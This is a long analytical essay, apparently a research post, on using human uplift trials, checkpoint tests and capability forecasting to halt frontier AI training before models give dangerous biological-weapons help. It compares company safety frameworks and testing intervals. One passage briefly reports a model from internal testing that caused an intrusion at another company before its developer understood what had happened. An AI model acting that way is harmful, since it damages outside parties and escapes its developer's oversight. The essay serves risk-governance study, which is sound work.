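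Such a schedule needs a wider safety margin than the lag alone would require, mostly because of the wait for the next trial to start. Suppose one trial tests a model just below the trigger and finds nothing alarming. The next trial starts six months later, and its result arrives 12 weeks after that. The margin between the trigger and the danger threshold has to cover the whole period of nearly nine months. It must be about fivefold if growth is ninefold a year, and 17-fold if growth is 50-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold and 2.5-fold for the 12-week lag alone.

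Benchmarks could shorten the wait by showing that a new model is much stronger, so that researchers run the next trial sooner. But Epoch AI found that AI systems had quickly approached perfect scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk. When two models both score close to the maximum, the benchmark cannot show which is more dangerous. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because they are unlikely to change its view of the risk. That is a sensible way to save effort as long as quicker tests can reliably identify the models that do push the frontier.

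In a footnote, Righetti suggests a more ambitious option for periods that require constant evidence. Researchers would run a continuous trial, which keeps recruiting people and observes how they perform as new models appear. If 20 people joined each week and each worked for eight weeks, recruiting 150 people to test a new model would take seven and a half weeks, and the last of them would finish about 16 weeks after the model arrived. That is slower than a well-prepared trial in which everyone starts together, but there is no six-month gap before it begins. The required margin would be only about twofold at ninefold growth and a little over threefold at 50-fold growth.

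New frontier models appear so often that a continuous trial recruiting 20 people a week would have too few participants per model if it tested them all, so researchers would have to choose the models that mattered most. They would also be tempted to check the results repeatedly and act on the first alarming figure. Ten evenly spaced checks of accumulating data, each at the usual 5% significance level, raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Statisticians have standard methods for setting a stricter threshold at each check, but these require somewhat more participants.

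### Which decisions a later trial can reverse

Righetti limits his proposal to decisions that a company can meaningfully reverse. A decision about safeguards fits this condition if the model runs on the company's own servers and the company has developed stronger safeguards in advance, as he recommends. Even then, the company cannot take back the help that people have already received.

Training fits the condition less well. In principle, a developer can undo the decision to train a dangerous model by deleting it, but only if nobody has copied the weights and the model has not already done damage. The developer may not know if either has happened. Fortune reported that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained a July 2026 intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own internal testing. No uplift trial would have measured that danger, but the case shows that a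 model can cause harm outside the company developing it before its release and before that company understands what has happened.

If someone steals a model's weights, a trial run after the theft is useful mainly for deciding how to respond, for example by strengthening checks on synthetic DNA orders. A company that doubts its security should therefore want the result before it trains the next model.

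Publishing the weights is the clearest exception. A developer that plans to do so should wait for the trial, because publication can never be reversed and a delay of ten to twelve weeks seems short by comparison. Trials may be most useful for open-weight models. These have usually trailed the best closed models by some months, so a trial of a leading closed model could finish before any open-weight model reached the same capability. Governments would then have evidence in time to stop the training or release of an open-weight model, even though the trial finished too late for the closed model it tested.

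### Mistaken clearance and mistaken halts

A null result is less reassuring than it seems if the trial was unlikely to detect an effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model doubles beginners' odds of success, and otherwise it makes no difference. The Active Site trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. If a trial with that chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate finds nothing, the probability of a doubling falls only from 20% to 14%. With a 95% chance of detection and the same false-alarm rate, a null result would reduce it to about 1%.

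Even that 1% applies only to the tested model, so developers should rely on a null result for only a limited amount of further progress. Righetti reports that several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat because of the Active Site result, a reasonable response to evidence about models from mid-2025. Anthropic did not treat that result as clearance for later models. In September 2026, the company found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and it applied safeguards as if the model could.

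A positive result can mislead too. It may be a fluke, or the harmless task may be much easier than the dangerous one it represents. The next model might also be safe to train for reasons the trial did not measure, such as excellent security. A mistaken halt would waste expensive chips and delay medical and scientific benefits.

Repeating the trial would catch most flukes. Two independent trials, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would both give false alarms only 1 time in 400. But requiring two positive results before any halt would be a poor rule, because two trials that each have a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling would both detect it only 13% of the time. The second trial would also double the lag. It makes more sense to pause training after one positive result and use the second trial to decide whether to continue the pause.

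Stopping a safe run usually does less harm than letting a dangerous one continue. A developer can resume a paused run from a checkpoint after a few months, but nobody can recall stolen weights or undo an attack. This favours a trigger that is fairly sensitive but not extremely so, since a rule that stopped the whole industry every year for no good reason would soon lose its political support.

### Expert trials as an earlier warning

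Most of the trials that could trigger a halt have used novices, but experts may benefit from less capable models. An expert knows what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer and can fill in a missing step. A model that is right only part of the time may therefore help an expert considerably while still misleading a novice. If so, a trial with experts would show an effect at a lower level of effective compute, and a halt based on it would leave more time before novices became dangerous.

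Expert trials can serve as a warning even if novices are the larger threat, because a warning only has to come first. There is good reason to care about novices, since there are so many more of them. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country of 300 million would have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would probably include none. This estimate assumes that experts are no more likely than others to attempt an attack, which is doubtful. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, had members with graduate degrees in science, and a senior US biodefence researcher was probably responsible for the anthrax attacks of 2001.

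The evidence that experts gain first is weak. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for biologists with doctorates and by 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Two exercises from 2026 suggest that the gap between experts and others may be closing, at least on paper. In June, Anthropic described an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Each spent 16 hours working with Claude Mythos 5 and a specialist in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams outscored all the plant disease teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

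Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. The specialists also noticed some problems that the model had missed. Both exercises were too small to establish whether specialists or generalists gain more from AI, and neither had a group without it. But if models can largely replace specialist knowledge, they may become dangerously helpful to people with less training soon after they become dangerously helpful to experts. An expert trial would then give less warning than the argument assumes. The biologists in both exercises had doctorates, so the gap between them and novices could still be wide, especially in the laboratory.

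Whether experts or novices get useful help first also depends on the task. Anthropic's lower threshold concerns people with basic training who make known weapons, and its higher one concerns well-resourced teams that develop new ones. Experts may get useful help with known weapons before novices do, but useful help with new weapons may come later than either. For the higher threshold, expert uplift is itself the danger, so a trial that waited until experts succeeded would give no early warning. Experts may also do an easier task well without AI, which would leave a trial little improvement to measure. People with some training, such as recent biology graduates, might provide the earliest clear signal for known weapons.

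Expert trials are hard to run partly because experts differ so much in skill and experience that chance could easily put more of the stronger ones in one group. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing people with themselves. Each expert does one task with the internet alone and a similar task with both the internet and a model, and half of them use the model first. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, a crossover trial needs only about 15% as many people as one with separate groups, or 30 instead of 200. However, the tasks have to be equally difficult, and what people learn from a model in one task may help them in the next.

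Experts also suit a halt rule because, unlike novices, they can take part repeatedly. A standing panel could therefore test each new model without recruiting again, provided that researchers kept producing new tasks. Existing trials are far from this. Anthropic's virology trial had 28 human participants: six with only the internet, ten with Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 with Mythos Preview. (The model produced five more plans by itself.) Each person had 16 hours of work over three days, which is short enough to fit a developer's schedule, but the trial tested only planning. No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

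## Testing smaller and partly trained models

A trial of a finished model can stop only later training runs. To stop a run already under way, a developer needs evidence from a weaker model that exists sooner, either a checkpoint of the same model or a smaller model built with similar methods. If the developer tests often enough as capabilities grow, one of these models should set off the trigger while it is still some way below the danger threshold.

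Anthropic turned this idea into a rule with specific numbers in 2023. It has since dropped the numbers, but they are still useful for working out how much time such a rule provides and where it can fail.

### Anthropic's 2023 rule

Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It aimed to set the trigger so that a model would need six times more effective compute to reach the danger threshold. This margin was larger than the fourfold interval so that training could safely continue during the tests.

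Testers could begin with a quick test, such as multiple-choice questions, and do more thorough work only if the model scored well. The policy also mentioned uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model, but only as a possible check before deploying a dangerous model. It did not require such a trial before a decision about training.

What happened after a model reached the trigger depended on Anthropic's security and on a closer look at the model:

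- If Anthropic already had the security measures for the next level of danger, it would activate them and continue training.
- If it did not, it would pause training and analyse the risk.
- If the analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, it would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the danger threshold, it would resume only after defining the next level and putting the necessary security in place.
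- If the model had already passed the threshold, it would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

The rule could therefore halt a current run, but only if the company's security had fallen behind. A company ready to guard a dangerous model could still train one.

### How little time the margin can leave

Suppose a checkpoint scores just under the trigger. By the next compute-based test, the model could be four times higher. That test sets off the trigger, but only 1.5-fold of the original sixfold margin is left (6 ÷ 4). At ninefold yearly growth, the leading models grow by that much in about 67 days. Eight weeks of laboratory work would fit, but would leave only 11 days to set up the trial and analyse the results, and a well-prepared team would probably need 70 to 84 days in all. At 50-fold yearly growth, the 38 days available would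 be too short even for the laboratory work.

The three-monthly tests would prevent this if progress were smooth. Ninefold yearly growth is only about 1.7-fold every three months, so a test would catch a model at no more than about 1.7 times the trigger, with nearly seven months of margin left. The worst case requires a fourfold jump within three months, which one large training run can easily produce.

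The yearly trend compares finished models, so it is a poor guide to how quickly effective compute grows during a run. A run starts from nothing and, if the same chips work on it throughout, uses computation at a steady rate. Suppose a run lasts 100 days and the finished model will be at ten times the trigger. If effective compute rises in proportion to the computation used, the model reaches the trigger on day 10 and the danger threshold on day 60. A test just before day 10 finds nothing, and the next is due just before day 40. That leaves about 20 days before the danger threshold, instead of the 67 implied by the yearly trend. By the same calculation, a run whose finished model will be at 20 times the trigger leaves about ten days.

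Anthropic's rule dealt with this by pausing the run once a test reached the trigger, so only the test had to be faster than training. A benchmark that takes hours or days would be fast enough. A laboratory trial would be too slow to stop a current run, but it could still help decide whether a paused run should resume.

### What became of the testing intervals

After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its own rule. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, a minor delay. More seriously, staff had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. They could not predict such a margin with confidence, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

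Anthropic then kept the fourfold interval, extended the three-month one to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. It explained that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That complaint is reasonable, but at 50-fold yearly growth, models gain about sevenfold in six months, which is more than the old margin. Only the compute-based tests could have given a timely warning at that rate.

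The version in force from May 2025 added a goal of completing each full assessment within about a month. Under this version, if a model was just below the danger threshold, Anthropic could allow less than a fourfold increase before stronger protections were in place. If the company had a model that needed better security than it could provide, it would compare every model in pretraining with that one and pause training on any that caught up.

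This last rule suggests how a developer could use a slow human trial to stop a current training run. Suppose a trial shows that a finished model, A, is dangerous. The developer can then use quick tests to compare A with a newer model, B, during B's training, and stop the run before B matches A. Staff would be comparing B with a model already shown to be dangerous, rather than estimating its distance from an abstract threshold. The method works only if the trial of A finishes before B catches up.

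Anthropic's current policy does not require testing after a set increase in effective compute, and the company no longer promises to pause unilaterally. Instead, it publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The report must cover all released models, but it must cover an unreleased model only if that model could pose much greater risks of sabotage by the AI or of automated AI research. The risk of biological weapons alone does not require the company to publish an analysis of an unreleased model.

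OpenAI started with a shorter interval. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Neither company adopted Anthropic's sixfold margin, but applying it to all three intervals shows how much the choice of interval matters.

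| Interval between tests | Margin left in the worst case | Time left at 9-fold yearly growth | Time left at 50-fold yearly growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3-fold | 183 days | 103 days |
| 4-fold (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.5-fold | 67 days | 38 days |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | None | None | None |

Only the twofold interval leaves enough time for a trial of ten to twelve weeks. But it requires three rounds of tests during a tenfold increase in effective compute, compared with one at the fourfold interval.

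OpenAI also dropped its testing interval. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties testing mainly to deployment, and the company selects a checkpoint for testing only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development. OpenAI kept a rule for its highest danger level, "critical", under which it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, also allows for assessment during development but commits the company to a full set of tests only before deployment. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) lets developers choose their own trigger points for lighter tests, such as a certain amount of time or training computation.

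Tests tied to deployment usually come too late to stop the training run. If a developer tests checkpoints only when its forecasts are worrying, it depends on those forecasts to show when a test is needed.

### Why a checkpoint can look safer than the finished model

In 2023 Anthropic planned to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them, because a checkpoint lacks the later stages of training. It counted a model as dangerous if extra training could make it dangerous for less than 1% of the cost of the original run. If developers now spend far more than 1% on reinforcement learning, a test that stays within that limit will miss much of what the finished model can do.

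Progress within a run can also be uneven. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which often improves the model noticeably. A checkpoint from the middle of the run lacks that improvement. Testers can partly correct for this by briefly training a copy of the checkpoint with smaller adjustments, but that takes time and chips.

People also get better at using a model after its training ends. They find better prompts and connect it to software that lets it search, run code or check its own work. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

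Early checkpoints are useful to testers because they have not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests, whereas a finished model may refuse to help even though it could.

Testing a checkpoint can also occasionally overstate the finished model's abilities. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) found that Pythia-70m, a small public model, learned to continue repeated sequences and then partly lost the ability later in training. Under Anthropic's 2023 rule, a model counted as dangerous if it was dangerous at any stage, which was sensible because a thief could steal a checkpoint as well as a finished model.

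An alarming result from a checkpoint is thus usually good evidence about the finished model, but a reassuring result is much weaker evidence. A developer could allow for this by setting a lower trigger for checkpoints than for finished models. To decide how much lower, it could test checkpoints from earlier runs and see how much each model had improved by the end of training.

Reinforcement learning causes a separate problem for any rule that counts effective compute. In 2025 Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, using data from areas such as coding and science. It measured improvements made after pretraining by calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. A testing interval based on pretraining loss would not have required any tests between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI gave a related reason for changing its approach in 2025. It said advances in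 reasoning could lead to new abilities with less training than before, so it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

A developer could instead test its models at fixed intervals during reinforcement learning, for example whenever a model gained three points on a broad capability index such as Epoch AI's. Quick benchmarks make this practical. Checkpoints from this stage resemble the finished model much more closely than pretraining checkpoints do, so the results should be more reliable. But these checkpoints come late in the run, when the model may already be dangerous.

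### Trying a checkpoint on people

A pretraining checkpoint is poorly suited to an uplift trial because it has learned to continue text rather than answer questions, and a beginner would struggle to get anything useful from it. Staff would have to train it at least to follow instructions and use tools, the minimum Anthropic set for its own thorough tests in 2025. A checkpoint from partway through reinforcement learning would be much easier to use.

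The developer would also have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. That seems manageable if participants work on supervised computers and the model stays on the company's servers. The Active Site trial already gave beginners such access to released models.

The harder problem is how long a trial takes. In the 100-day run described above, a laboratory trial of the day-40 checkpoint would produce its result between day 110 and day 124, after the run had ended and after the model had passed the danger threshold on day 60. The developer could therefore use such a trial to halt the current run only if it paused training while the trial took place.

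If a training run uses 100,000 chips, each worth $2 an hour, pausing it and leaving the chips idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or about $400 million over 12 weeks. That is roughly 200 times the cost of the Active Site trial.

This is close to an upper limit for a run of that size, because the developer can still use the chips to serve customers, run small experiments or train models well below the trigger. It would still earn something from them, though perhaps less than from its most important project. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep its existing models available to customers in the meantime.

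The delay may do a company more harm than the cost of the chips. At the recent rate of progress, a 12-week hold would set a company back about three points on Epoch AI's index, which is most of the recent gap between the top three models. A leading company that paused alone could well lose its lead. If all the leading companies had to hold their runs under the same conditions, that disadvantage would mostly disappear.

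A shorter trial would make a hold much easier to accept. Participants in Anthropic's virology trial needed only three days. With a standing panel of experts and graders ready to start, a planning trial of a checkpoint might take about two weeks, and leaving the chips idle for that long would cost at most about $67 million. The developer could reasonably pause the run when a benchmark reaches the trigger, test the checkpoint in a planning trial, and start a laboratory trial only if the plans were good enough to cause concern. Most runs would never reach the laboratory trial. But plans are weaker evidence than laboratory work, so the developer would sometimes hold a harmless run for months.

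A developer that confirms a model has a dangerous ability may not have to abandon the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes a procedure for intervening during training. The developer decides in advance what range is acceptable for a chosen measure, then monitors it at each checkpoint. If the measure leaves that range, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, change the training data and continue, then test whether the ability has come back. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale.

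Changing the training data could plausibly help with biological risks. Barez and colleagues describe the Deep Ignorance project, which removed material related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not learn the targeted knowledge, and attackers found it hard to add later by fine-tuning. It is still unknown whether this works at frontier scale. If a model had learned such material early in pretraining, the developer might also have to restart from near the beginning and lose most of the run.

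The developer could avoid the hold by running the human trial on a smaller model first. It could train one with a tenth of the planned computation, give it the full course of reinforcement learning so that participants would have a proper assistant to work with, and complete the trial before starting the expensive large run. But researchers could infer little about the large model from the result unless they could predict what a tenfold increase in computation would add.

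### Signs that an ability is about to appear

Such predictions are difficult because some abilities appear suddenly. Small models may all score no better than chance on a task that a somewhat larger model does well. If researchers test only the small models in the usual way, they see no sign that the larger one will have the ability.

Snell and colleagues found a partial solution to this problem in 2024. According to Barez and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. Researchers can vary the amount of fine-tuning data and measure how far the point of emergence shifts. For example, an ability might appear at half the usual level of training computation after a little fine-tuning and at a quarter after a lot. From that pattern, researchers can estimate the level at which it will appear without fine-tuning, even if all their models are still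 below it. Using only small models, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

Fourfold was also Anthropic's old testing interval. If the prediction worked equally well for fourfold growth in effective compute, it would give about seven and a half months' warning when effective compute grows ninefold a year, and a little over four months when it grows 50-fold. Either would be long enough for a well-prepared laboratory trial, but fourfold is well short of the tenfold gap between the small and large models in the example above.

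The method would also be awkward to use for biological weapons, because researchers would have to fine-tune models on the dangerous task itself. Fine-tuning on a harmless substitute would be safer, but then they would need evidence that the two abilities appear at about the same point.

Barez and colleagues describe how Biderman and colleagues (2023) used small models and checkpoints to forecast which passages a large model would memorise. Biderman and colleagues argued that such forecasts should above all avoid misses. A miss means training a full model that leaks the passage, but a false alarm wastes only a small trial run. The same reasoning holds for dangerous abilities as long as the alarm comes early, but a false alarm late in a large run wastes much more computing.

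Other researchers look inside a model for structures that form before an ability shows in its behaviour. In nearly all of this work, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers find the early sign after training, when they already know what happened. Howe's study is an exception because he fixed his forecasting rules before testing them on new training runs.

Howe studied induction, the simple ability to predict C after seeing "A B C" and then "A B" again. Before a model can do this, it usually develops a component that tracks which item came just before each position in the text. Howe trained 30 very small models with identical settings but different random starting points, and measured when this component formed and when the ability followed.

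The component formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training up to that point. The ability appeared earlier in runs where the component formed earlier, with a correlation of 0.98. The training loss predicted the order in which runs gained the ability equally well, but typically only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

Howe used half of the 30 runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within that window in all 15 of the others. Without changing the rule, he then tested it on new runs. It was correct in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

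The lead time depended on the training settings. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment to the weights is, the lead time more than doubled. The ratio between the two step counts was much more stable, with the ability appearing after about 1.19 times as many steps as the early sign. A revised rule using this ratio was correct in all five runs of another blind test. In total, Howe's forecasts were correct in 39 out of 40 runs.

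To measure false alarms, Howe also trained 33 models that could not develop the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The internal component alone was unreliable. In a language designed to make it useful for other reasons, it raised a false alarm in all 10 models that could not learn induction. When Howe also required an early improvement in behaviour at the same time as the internal sign, none of the 33 models raised a false alarm. With so few models, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 9%.

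These results are good, but the models are tiny by current standards. The ones Howe trained had at most two layers, and he did all the work on a single consumer graphics card. He also checked public models with up to about a billion weights and found that the internal sign came first in those too. But public collections usually contain only one run for each combination of settings, so he could not use them to test whether the method predicts the timing of individual runs.

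A frontier developer would be in a similar position, with one very expensive run and no comparison models that cannot learn the ability. It would have to use smaller models to set the forecast window and hope that the ratio held at a much larger scale. Barez and colleagues report that abilities generally emerge at similar stages in runs with different random starting points, but that some runs differ substantially, so the developer's only run could be an exception.

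Even if the ratio did hold, the warning would be short. In the 100-day run, the first sign of an ability that appeared on day 60 would come around day 50. Ten days would be enough time to pause the run and do quick tests, but not to complete even a two-week planning trial unless training was paused.

Developers would also need to know what to look for. Howe points out that induction has a known early sign, but most dangerous abilities do not. Guiding a beginner through laboratory work probably draws on many abilities, including factual knowledge, planning and noticing what the person has misunderstood. Some of these may improve gradually, with no sudden change to forecast, and uplift could reach a dangerous level without a new ability appearing.

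## Forecasting a model's capabilities before it is trained

Before a training run begins, there is no checkpoint to test, so a developer can only use smaller or older models and its plans for the run to forecast what the model will be able to do. A developer that calls off a run at this stage loses little, because it has no half-trained model to abandon and can use the chips for other work. But the decision depends on forecasting the model's capabilities, and researchers have so far been much better at predicting a model's loss than what it can do.

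### Predicting loss

Pretraining loss falls in a regular way as developers add computation. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, known as a scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues popularised in 2022:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nothing can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E and the constants A, B, a and b by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses.

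Suppose E is 1.7, both exponents are 0.3, and the other two terms are each 0.2 for a small model, giving a loss of 2.1. Making the model and its training dataset each ten times as large halves both terms, because 10^0.3 is about 2, so the loss falls to 1.9. This takes 100 times as much computation, because training computation is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. Another hundredfold increase in computation would lower the loss only to 1.8.

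Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The predictions were good, but only after a very thorough search for the best training settings. An accurate fit required trying 256 combinations of settings for each model size, and fits based on 16 were unreliable. When extrapolated to much larger models, separate fits that agreed closely on the small models gave quite different predictions, mainly because E is hard to estimate from small models. A frontier developer can afford far larger test models, so its forecasts of loss should be considerably better.

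### From loss to task scores

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can plan an experiment. Forecasters need another curve, from loss to the score on a task, and they usually assume that it is S-shaped. Weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100%, and the score changes quickly in between. The standard formula is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

where z rises steadily as the loss falls. To continue the example, suppose that models score 10% at a loss of 1.95, 50% at 1.90 and 90% at 1.85. The table gives the result if a model's actual loss turns out 0.02 lower than the forecast.

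| Forecast loss | Forecast score | Actual loss | Actual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00 | 1% | 1.98 | 3% |
| 1.95 | 10% | 1.93 | 21% |
| 1.90 | 50% | 1.88 | 71% |
| 1.85 | 90% | 1.83 | 96% |

In the steep part of the curve, an error of about 1% in the loss becomes an error of 21 points in the score. Under the scaling law above, that 1% error, a difference of 0.02, corresponds to roughly a doubling of compute, which is modest given how uncertain estimates of effective compute are. The same error barely changes the score at the bottom of the curve, so a forecaster can have an excellent record until a model starts to become dangerous.

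Weak models' scores are also poor evidence of where the steep part begins. Suppose a small model answers 10 of 500 questions correctly (2%) and a second model with ten times the computation answers 20 (4%). If z rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase, a third model with 100 times the computation of the second should score about 15%. If the second model had answered 30 (6%), the forecast would have been 38%. A model whose true rate is 5% will often score 4% or 6% by luck, so luck alone could produce either forecast.

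Many tasks do not follow a clean curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, got worse with scale or suddenly jumped. The results also depended on details of the set-up. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one study but improved smoothly in another. The tasks are fairly old, so 39% is not an estimate for today's frontier models, but a forecaster can't assume that scores on a new test of dangerous knowledge will improve predictably.

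Differences in training data make it even harder to forecast capability from loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in what they could do. Loss tracks capability closely only while the data stay the same, and a developer that wants a better model has good reason to change them.

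### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The jumps are the most worrying of these irregularities for a halt rule, and researchers disagree about whether they are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues called abilities that appear in such jumps "emergent" in 2022. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out the same year that dangerous abilities might appear this way, without warning.

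Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness may come from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its success rate on each step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. On a chart of whole-task scores, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model was improving steadily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the more general point that a pass/fail benchmark records only how often some underlying score is above a threshold, so benchmark results can jump while the underlying score changes smoothly.

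The way a test is scored explains many jumps in ability, but probably not all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains under smoother scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which scoring alone would be unlikely to produce.

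The argument about scoring is only partly reassuring for a halt rule. A forecaster who measures success on each step can often see an ability coming, but someone trying to make a weapon may need to get every step right. In that case, steady progress in the model would still produce a sudden change in what that person could do. Programmers seem to have experienced something similar. Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote that two models released in November 2025 were only incrementally better than earlier ones but had crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many much harder coding problems became solvable.

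Forecasters should therefore predict partial progress as well as final success, and a rule's trigger should probably be based on partial progress. In the ten-step example, a trigger at 70% success per step would take effect when the model completed only 3% of whole tasks.

### Forecasting scores after reinforcement learning

Most scaling laws cover only pretraining and leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied both stages together using chess, where a computer can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, trained them further on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning and fitted this formula:

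score = f(loss) + g × log10(C/C0)

Pretraining loss predicts the score a model will reach with a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning computation. Each tenfold increase in that computation raises the score further, and the gain was larger for models that had seen more pretraining data. If the predicted score is 40% and each tenfold increase adds 8 percentage points, a model trained with ten times the reference amount should score 48%.

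At the largest reference amount, ranking the models by pretraining loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by final score (a correlation of 0.99). Loss predicted scores after reinforcement learning better than scores just before it. This suggests that a developer could forecast a finished model's capabilities from its planned pretraining and reinforcement learning.

However, the models were small, and Shen and colleagues checked the pattern outside chess only once, in a mathematics experiment with one model of 1 billion weights. The straight line also holds only until scores begin to level off. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability below 5%. Judging the model by its preferred moves before reinforcement learning would have missed them.

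In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best models perform for a given amount of pretraining computation. For each of six benchmarks, they used results from thousands of publicly available models to draw an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. They checked each curve against models from the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve, especially in the earliest comparison.

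An upper limit of this kind suits a halt rule better than an average, because the rule has to guard against the most capable model a developer might plausibly get. But these checks covered only amounts of computation that the earlier models had already used, so they tested whether a curve still holds a few months later. A developer planning its largest run ever needs to know whether the curve holds at larger amounts of computation.

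More accurate methods exist for runs already under way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a trained predictor with an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws. The predictor uses scores from earlier in the run, so it cannot help decide whether to start a run.

### A forecast for frontier agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the best public test of forecasting on frontier models. They compared six methods of predicting how well AI agents would do on difficult practical tasks. Two predict a benchmark score directly, from either training computation or a model's release date. The other four first predict a measure of general ability, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either the model's rating in Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, or a single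 number summarising its scores on several benchmarks.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues put 38 models in order of release, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the scores of the later ones. The best method used the release date to predict the benchmark summary, then used the summary to predict the score, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points for frontier models. Using the Chatbot Arena rating instead gave an error of 9.5 points, and the worst method was off by about 20. Some of the test periods were as short as two months, so these errors are probably smaller than those of a forecast made a year ahead.

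The researchers based their actual forecasts on release dates and Chatbot Arena ratings, because both are public. They made separate predictions for a simple set-up and for the best set-up anyone would publish. The difference can be large. With the same Claude model, their simple set-up solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while the best public one solved 62.2%.

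| Benchmark | Set-up | Forecast for January 2026 | Nearest comparable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 76.8% (February 2026) |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Best public | 66% | 89% (model from November 2025) |

The forecast for the best software agents was quite good. Pimpale and colleagues expected the leading score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% around March 2026, and insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April. The 80.9% figure comes from There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists dated results.

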